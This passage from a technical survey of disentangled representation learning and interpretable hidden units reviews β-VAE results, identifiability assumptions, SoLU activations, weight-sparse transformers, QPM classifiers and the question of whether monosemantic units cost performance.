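| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

Allowing correlated noise removed most of the advantage, which is good evidence for the explanation. But even the best score is low. This measure is stricter than the one on which β-VAE scored 99%, because it gives a factor a high score only if one latent variable carries much more information about it than any other does.

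The explanation also requires the factors to affect the pixels by different amounts. If position and size both had a weight of 16, the lowest error would be 0.32 with or without the rotation. Horizontal and vertical position have nearly equal weights, since moving a shape sideways changes about as many pixels as moving it up. Yet Higgins and colleagues found that latent variables very often followed the horizontal and vertical axes, so something else must also contribute.

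### Invariance and independence in classifiers

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, approached the question from the side of classifiers. A classifier needs to keep whatever information about the image x predicts the label y. Anything else that affects the image, such as position when the label is size, is a nuisance n. For a representation z that keeps all the information about the label, they proved that

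I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

If four sizes are equally common, the size label carries 2 bits. A representation that determines the label and holds 5 bits about the image can hold at most 3 bits about position, and one that holds only 2 bits can hold none. A network that stores as little as possible while still predicting the label therefore becomes insensitive to position, even though it was not explicitly trained to ignore it.

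Achille and Soatto's second result concerns total correlation, their measure of disentanglement. For a single linear layer with noisy weights, the sum of I(x; z) and the total correlation falls when the weights contain less information about the training data. Ordinary training may limit this information by itself, so they conclude that it favours invariant and disentangled representations. However, their bound for several layers covers only I(x; z), not total correlation.

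Their definition is also weaker than the usual one. The rotated code u has a total correlation of zero, so it counts as disentangled even though each entry mixes position and size. Higgins and colleagues had already objected to independence as a criterion for this reason. A classifier can also discard position, but a generative model has to keep it and give it its own latent variable. The theory helps explain why classifiers ignore nuisances, but not why single units or latent variables would match single factors.

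### Assumptions that rule out the mixed code

After 2019, researchers turned to what they could add to unsupervised training. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) recommends settings with a few labels or with weaker forms of supervision, such as images grouped by a shared factor. Labels for position and size directly distinguish z from u.

Pairs of images can do the same without labels for the factor's value. Suppose some pairs share their size and others share their position. If one latent variable must be equal within every pair that shares size, it can depend only on size. By the same argument, another latent variable can be made to depend only on position. This excludes every mixture of the two, including the nonlinear ones in the theorem, but it requires knowing what each pair has in common. The idea is older than the theorem. Chen and colleagues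 describe how DC-IGN used grouped images to learn separate codes for pose and lighting, though the images were computer-rendered.

Changes over time can also make the factors identifiable, meaning that only one solution fits the data, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the latent variables. Suppose the variance of position is 1 in one part of a video and 4 in another, while the variance of size stays at 1. In the second part, the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so a method that requires independent latent variables in both parts can reject this rotation. Excluding nonlinear mixtures takes stronger conditions. Locatello and colleagues cite identifiability proofs for data with temporal structure.

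Other proposals constrain the code instead of the data. One requires latent variables to be non-negative and penalises their energy, the sum of their squares. If position and size are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average energy is 0.67. Rotating them by 45 degrees makes some values negative, and shifting these back above zero raises the energy to 1.17, so minimising the energy would favour the unmixed code. But the theorem's nonlinear mixture fills the same square just as evenly, so it has no negative values and the same energy. The constraint therefore works only if the decoder is also kept simple, for example by a penalty on its weights.

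Quantised codes, in which each latent variable can take only a few values, have the same weakness. Two latent variables with four values each can encode four positions and four sizes. A rotation would need seven values for each variable, because the sum and the difference of two numbers from 0 to 3 can each take seven values. However, the 16 combinations of position and size can also be assigned to the 16 codes in any order, and nearly all of the roughly 20 trillion orders mix the factors. Here too, the method has to rely on the assumption that the right code is the easiest to decode.

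### Results on photographs

It is hard to tell whether these methods work on natural images, because the standard scores require the true factors, which are unknown for ordinary photographs. In a 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues observed that, with few exceptions, research still used synthetic data.

For photographs, most of the evidence in the original papers is visual. Chen and colleagues found codes for hairstyle, glasses and emotion in celebrity photographs. Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE with β = 250 on the same collection and found latent variables for face direction, emotion and hairstyle, but the model did not cleanly separate sunglasses. Another latent variable changed an elderly man into a younger woman. Higgins and colleagues list this among the factors the model discovered, although most people would call age and gender two factors.

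The assumption that factors are independent also fails for photographs. If the true factors tend to occur together, as age and glasses do, penalizing dependence between latent variables pushes a model away from those factors. StyleGAN2's style parameters have given the clearest separation of face attributes so far, even though StyleGAN2 was trained without such a penalty.

For photographs, training on pairs of related images seems more promising than constraining the latent code, because video supplies many such pairs. But consecutive frames often differ in several factors at once, and then the argument that pairs can separate the factors no longer holds exactly.

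Recent work has turned to diffusion models, which avoid much of the blur of a VAE. A better decoder alone does not get around the theorem, because u and z lead to the same pictures however good the decoder is, so these methods need a further assumption. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) cites work that tries to supply one through the architecture, using a diffusion model's cross-attention layers to favour separate factors. *DiffSDA* (2025) applies diffusion models to sequences, where changes over time provide information that single images lack. Sharper pictures would make such methods more useful for photographs, but they are not evidence that each latent variable controls one factor.

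## Training hidden units to be interpretable

Separating the latent variables of a generative model does not make its hidden units interpretable. To get interpretable hidden units, researchers have changed how the units learn, for example by adding a term to the objective, replacing the activation function or removing most of the connections. Most interpretability researchers instead analyse finished models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) classifies mechanistic interpretability, the effort to translate a network's computations into algorithms that people can follow, as this kind of analysis.

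When a network is trained to keep concepts apart in one layer, it may mix them in another layer instead, or in activity too weak for the researchers' test to detect. Analyzing a network after training does not carry this risk. If training for interpretability increases the number of readable units, researchers therefore need to check whether the mixing has moved elsewhere.

### One object part for each unit

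Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave each unit in the top convolutional layers its own training objective, which encourages the unit to respond to a single part of a single kind of object, such as the head of a cat. The method doesn't require labels for the parts, only the category labels that the network would be trained on anyway.

The objective compares the unit's activation map with a set of templates. An n-by-n map has n² positive templates, one for each position where the part might be. The template for position μ has the value

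t(i, j) = τ × max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

at grid point (i, j), where d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from there to μ, and τ is a small positive constant. On a 14-by-14 map, the values are positive up to three steps from μ and reach their minimum, −τ, at seven steps. A negative template, for images of other categories, is −τ everywhere. The loss for the unit is

loss = −I(X; T)

where I is the mutual information between the unit's maps X and the templates T. The loss is low if every map clearly fits one template. The unit then has to be active for one category and silent for the rest, and active in one place instead of several.

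Each unit belongs to the category that activates it most. Training pulls the unit's activation map towards the template centred on the map's highest value for images of that category, and towards the negative template for all other images. The network also uses the positive templates as masks that remove activity far from the peak. On a 14-by-14 map, at most 25 of the 196 values remain.

Zhang and colleagues tested the units on six kinds of animal with labelled parts. For each part, they counted the share of images in which the unit's active region overlapped the part with an IoU above 0.2, and gave the unit the share for its best part. These are the averages for networks that each learned to recognise one animal:

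| Network | Ordinary training | With the unit loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 |

The scores rose in all but one of the 24 combinations of network and animal. However, Zhang and colleagues computed them after the mask had removed everything far from the peak. Some of the gain may come from the mask rather than from more selective units. Testing a network with the mask but without the loss would separate the two effects.

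The parts were also few and coarse. A cat had five parts, and its "head" included the eyes, ears and nose. The units in the top layer mostly matched heads, so the number of unique detectors could be low even if every unit was interpretable.

The method does not suit every concept. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a follow-up, states that the loss assumes a single target object in each image. The loss also ties each unit to one category. The tree units that emerge in scene classifiers meet neither condition, because trees appear in many kinds of scene, often several at a time. Zhang and colleagues left textures and parts shared between categories to future work. Their loss also applies only to the top convolutional layers, so the layers before and after can still mix concepts.

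### An activation function that favours single units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of language models. Most transformers at the time used GELU, which acts on each unit separately. The replacement, SoLU, makes the units of a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives the larger numbers much larger shares. If one unit has the value 4 and three others have 0, SoLU leaves them almost unchanged, at about 3.8 and 0. If all four have the value 1, SoLU reduces each to 0.25. SoLU therefore shrinks a feature spread over several units much more than a feature on a single unit.

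SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models then performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. The models then performed as well as ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

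Some of the authors then judged neurons without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading usually 20 passages that strongly activated it. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% without SoLU and 42% with it. Each model contributed 60 neurons, so this last difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

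Neurons in the one-layer model act directly on the predictions for the next piece of text, so their descriptions could also be checked against their effect on the output. One neuron was active on text in base64, a code that writes data as random-looking letters and digits. Its outgoing weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words, which is consistent with its description.

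The normalisation step may also have let the mixing return. In a layer of eight units, for example, a feature might have the value 1 on four units and 0 on the others. SoLU reduces the four values to about 0.18. Normalisation then turns them into 1 and the zeros into −1, as it would have done without SoLU. The feature reaches the next layer at full strength, but the researchers examined activity before normalisation, where its values looked negligible. Elhage and colleagues consider this effect a likely reason for the recovery in performance, and say that SoLU may make some features readable while hiding others more deeply.

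They later concluded that their interpretability test was a poor guide for designing monosemantic models, because it covers only strong responses. This is a particular problem for SoLU, which works by making weak activity weaker. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU also scored about halfway between the two designs, so competition between units may account for only part of the gain.

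### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues restricted the connections between units instead of the units' activity. A neuron with only a few input and output connections has less opportunity to combine unrelated features, and researchers have fewer connections to trace.

They trained small transformers on Python code with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. After each update, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited activations, keeping about a quarter of the values at each point in the network.

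Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of the circuit that each of 20 simple tasks requires. In each task, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

To find a circuit, they gave every node a switch. A node here is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Turning a switch off fixes the node at its average activity over the training data. A search then adjusts the switches to reduce

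task loss + k × number of nodes left on

where k sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. The search stops at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss on the training data. Size means the number of connections, which favours sparse models to some extent, because two groups of ten nodes can have 100 connections between them in a dense model but far fewer if most weights are zero. Ablations give more direct evidence that the circuits matter. The model can still do a task when everything outside the task's circuit is fixed at average values, but it does much worse when only the circuit's few nodes are fixed.

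### The circuit that closes a string

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe handles quotation marks. It depends on an attention head, which lets one position in a text copy information from earlier positions. The head compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier one to decide where to read, and copies the "value" it finds there. The circuit works in four steps:

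1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either type. Gao and colleagues call it the quote detector.
2. A second neuron in the same layer, the quote-type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, a later attention head always has the same positive query. It uses the quote detector as its key, so it reads from the position of the opening mark.
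4. The head copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may also take part in other computations. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes in the circuit had one meaning across all the training text.

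A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far, so a higher average indicates deeper nesting. But the average also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens (pieces of text) give an average of 0.05, while one in ten tokens gives 0.1, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as flat. The complete model did fail on long nested lists. It also made mistakes when an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list raised the average.

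Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, which suggests they may count brackets in a similar way. Predicting a new error from a circuit is better evidence than finding a label that fits a unit's strongest responses. But Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study in detail because the circuits seemed simple, and each took about a day's work. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, which would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

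### What sparse weights cost

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model's circuits smaller but makes it worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. It has more possible places for each connection and fewer connections per neuron.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Training still computes a gradient for every weight, including those it then sets to zero, and many neurons end up inactive. The researchers could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and they do not expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. Training on more data improved predictions but generally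 made the circuits larger.

In the harder tasks, a concept was still often spread over several nodes that also did other work, though there was much less of this mixing than in dense models. Some nodes, like the bracket average, also carry information in how active they are, so describing only when they are active leaves out part of what they represent.

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two side by side, with small translating networks, called bridges, between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, which concerned the colon at the end of certain lines of code. The dense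 model's own units stay as mixed as before, and the bridge separates what they mix, much as a sparse autoencoder does.

### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but it may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could cover a weight's effect on all kinds of text in the model's training data.

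They set one MLP weight to zero, found the positions in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these passages to a language model. It wrote up to 100 short programs that each picked out the positions where the weight should matter. To test a program f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f applies, and measured

recovery(f) = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the original model's loss, L_∅ is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where f applies. The weight was then restored only where f does not apply, which should recover almost nothing.

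Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only at the predicted positions leaves the loss 0.0002 above the original, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else instead leaves the loss 0.0009 above the original, so recovery is 0.1. This weight would pass, because the test requires recovery of at least 0.75 in the first case and at most 0.25 in the second. A program that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically.

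The share of nonzero weights that passed depended heavily on how strict the test was:

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model for Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model for simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model for simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

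The abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The last column is the most trustworthy because the others include some weights that pass by chance on one sample of text.

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. The code model may score higher partly because Python is more regular than prose. On the strictest test, the sparse story model's share of readable nonzero weights is about six times the dense one's, but roughly 90% of its nonzero weights still lack a reliable description. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed. Some of those that failed may matter in ways too varied for a short program to describe, so sparse connections have reduced the mixing but not removed it.

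### Classifiers with five features per class

Another approach restricts how a classifier combines the units in its last hidden layer, called features. *QPM* (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, 2025) assigns five features to each class and adds them, each with a weight of 1, to get the class's score. A bird species might get its score from features for a hooked beak, a grey back and three other traits.

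Training has three stages. First, an ordinary network learns the task with an extra loss term that encourages its features to differ. Second, an optimisation program selects a small set of features and assigns them to classes. According to *DINO-QPM* (2026), which applies the scheme to features from a large pretrained image model, the program favours features that correlate with the class, differ from one another and respond to a small area of the image. Third, training continues with the assignments fixed, so that each feature adapts to its classes.

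*QPM* reports a smaller loss of accuracy than earlier classifiers of this kind. But Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *MonoQPM* that QPM's features still mix concepts. They trained QPM with 50 features on photographs of 200 kinds of bird and 196 kinds of car. Each feature then had to help identify about 40 classes, and many were used for both birds and cars. A bird and a car may share a colour, but colour can't identify a type of car that comes in many colours, so these features almost certainly respond to at least two different things.

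The result shows that one unit can respond to several concepts even where the next layer cannot separate them by combining units. A unit that has to be active for 40 classes can meet that requirement by detecting two or three unrelated things.

Norrenbrock and colleagues then split the features without retraining the network. For each feature, they recorded which channels in earlier layers were active when the network correctly classified an image of one of the feature's classes. They reduced each record to a single number that separated the classes well, then clustered the numbers, using a statistical criterion to choose how many clusters to form. They treated each cluster as a concept, which gave an average of 2.6 concepts per feature for birds and 4.9 for ImageNet.

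In the mixed collection, no concept combined birds with cars in any of the three convolutional networks tested. The method had no labels for "bird" and "car", but it did use the names of the individual classes, which makes this separation less surprising.

The original unit still responds to both birds and cars after the split. To decide which concept an image contains, the new model checks which of the feature's classes has the highest score. If that class is a bird, the bird concept receives the unit's activity and the car concept does not. The separation therefore depends on class scores that the network computed using the mixed unit. The split gives a clearer account of the decision, but it does not produce a hidden unit that detects only one concept.

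### Separate groups of units

A network can also separate concepts by reserving units for certain inputs. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combined this idea with forward-forward training, in which each layer learns from its own objective and no error signal passes back through the network.

The images first go through CLIP, which describes each one as a list of numbers. A three-layer module then receives these lists. Its units form groups, and each group trains on images from one broad category, with about 300 such categories for ImageNet. A layer's "goodness" is the mean square of its activity,

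G = (1/M) Σ h²

where h is the activity of one unit and M is the number of units in the group. Training raises G when the input combines two images from the same category and lowers it when the images come from different categories.

In Tang and colleagues' examples, units in deeper layers respond to more abstract things. One in the first layer responds to eggnog, one in the second to things that fasten or link, such as padlocks and chains, and one in the third to water in the background. Language models judged that a short explanation fitted about 83% of the images that most activated the units.

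That figure is weak evidence about typical units. Tang and colleagues tested only 430 units, which they selected because each unit's top images resembled one another. They also wrote and scored each explanation on the same 20 images, and reported no scores for untrained units or for CLIP's own units. The module sits on top of CLIP and doesn't change the mixing inside CLIP.

Mixture-of-experts models divide the work in each layer among many small networks, called experts, without using category labels. A router selects a few experts for each piece of text. Gao and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this might reduce mixing, where one unit responds to several things, because a model that uses only some of its weights at a time can have more of them for the same amount of computation. Ordinary experts are dense networks, so mixing can still occur within each one.

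Experts can be as small as a single neuron. One such network reportedly predicts text better for the same amount of computation and is easier to interpret, provided its neurons have no nonlinear function of their own. This result need not conflict with the idea that nonlinear functions favour the unit axes, since choosing neurons one at a time also treats each axis separately.

### Whether monosemantic units make a network worse

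If superposition helps a network store more features, forcing each unit to represent one concept should reduce performance. Performance did fall with SoLU alone, and accuracy fell when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded class selectivity, which fits this prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' networks for single animals, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4%, so its error rate more than tripled.

Tang and colleagues also trained whole networks with their forward-forward algorithm. They argue that it performs well, but it beats only other forward-forward methods. Its accuracy was 75.8% on CIFAR-10, against 87.9% for ordinary training, and 49.9% on CIFAR-100, against 65.9%. The gap may be due more to training without an error signal than to making units monosemantic, especially since the interpretability scores came from the module attached to CLIP and not from these networks.

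In other experiments, accuracy held steady or even rose. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks to tell six animals apart, their method raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.6% for VGG-16 and from 81.9% to 88.0% for VGG-M. They suggest that clearer units early in training made later learning easier. However, they also added a convolutional layer that the ordinary networks apparently lacked, which may explain some of the gain.

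Norrenbrock and colleagues used conformal prediction to measure the benefit of splitting features. This method gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and the set contains the right label in a chosen share of cases, so a better classifier needs smaller sets. On ImageNet, when the sets had to contain the right label 88% of the time, splitting the features reduced their average size to 66% of what it had been, though the split model still did far worse than the dense network it came from. The split leaves the top answer unchanged by design, so the gain comes from ruling out unlikely classes. In a small transformer, one of the two measures of set size got slightly worse.

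They also cite studies by Sawmya and colleagues (2024) and Kong and colleagues (2025) in which splitting neurons improved performance. Most individual neurons in those networks remained uninterpretable, so reducing interference between features may improve performance even when it does not make units interpretable.

Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what the experiments hold constant. In the toy model with two rare features, storing both in one dimension is better than storing only one, but adding a second dimension removes the error and lets each feature have its own unit. Preventing features from sharing units should therefore hurt a narrow layer much more than a wide one.

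The larger experiments roughly fit this account. SoLU kept the number of units the same and lost performance until normalisation let features share units again. Splitting QPM's features more than doubled their number, and widening the weight-sparse transformers improved both their predictions and their circuits. Sparse transformers also need a lot of computation, but that is a separate issue, which comes largely from how such networks train and run.

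It is unclear how wide a layer would have to be for sharing to bring no advantage. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining mixing might disappear if their models' layers, which have thousands of units, were as wide as typical sparse autoencoders, which have millions of features. They add that sharing features within groups of a few units may be useful at any width.
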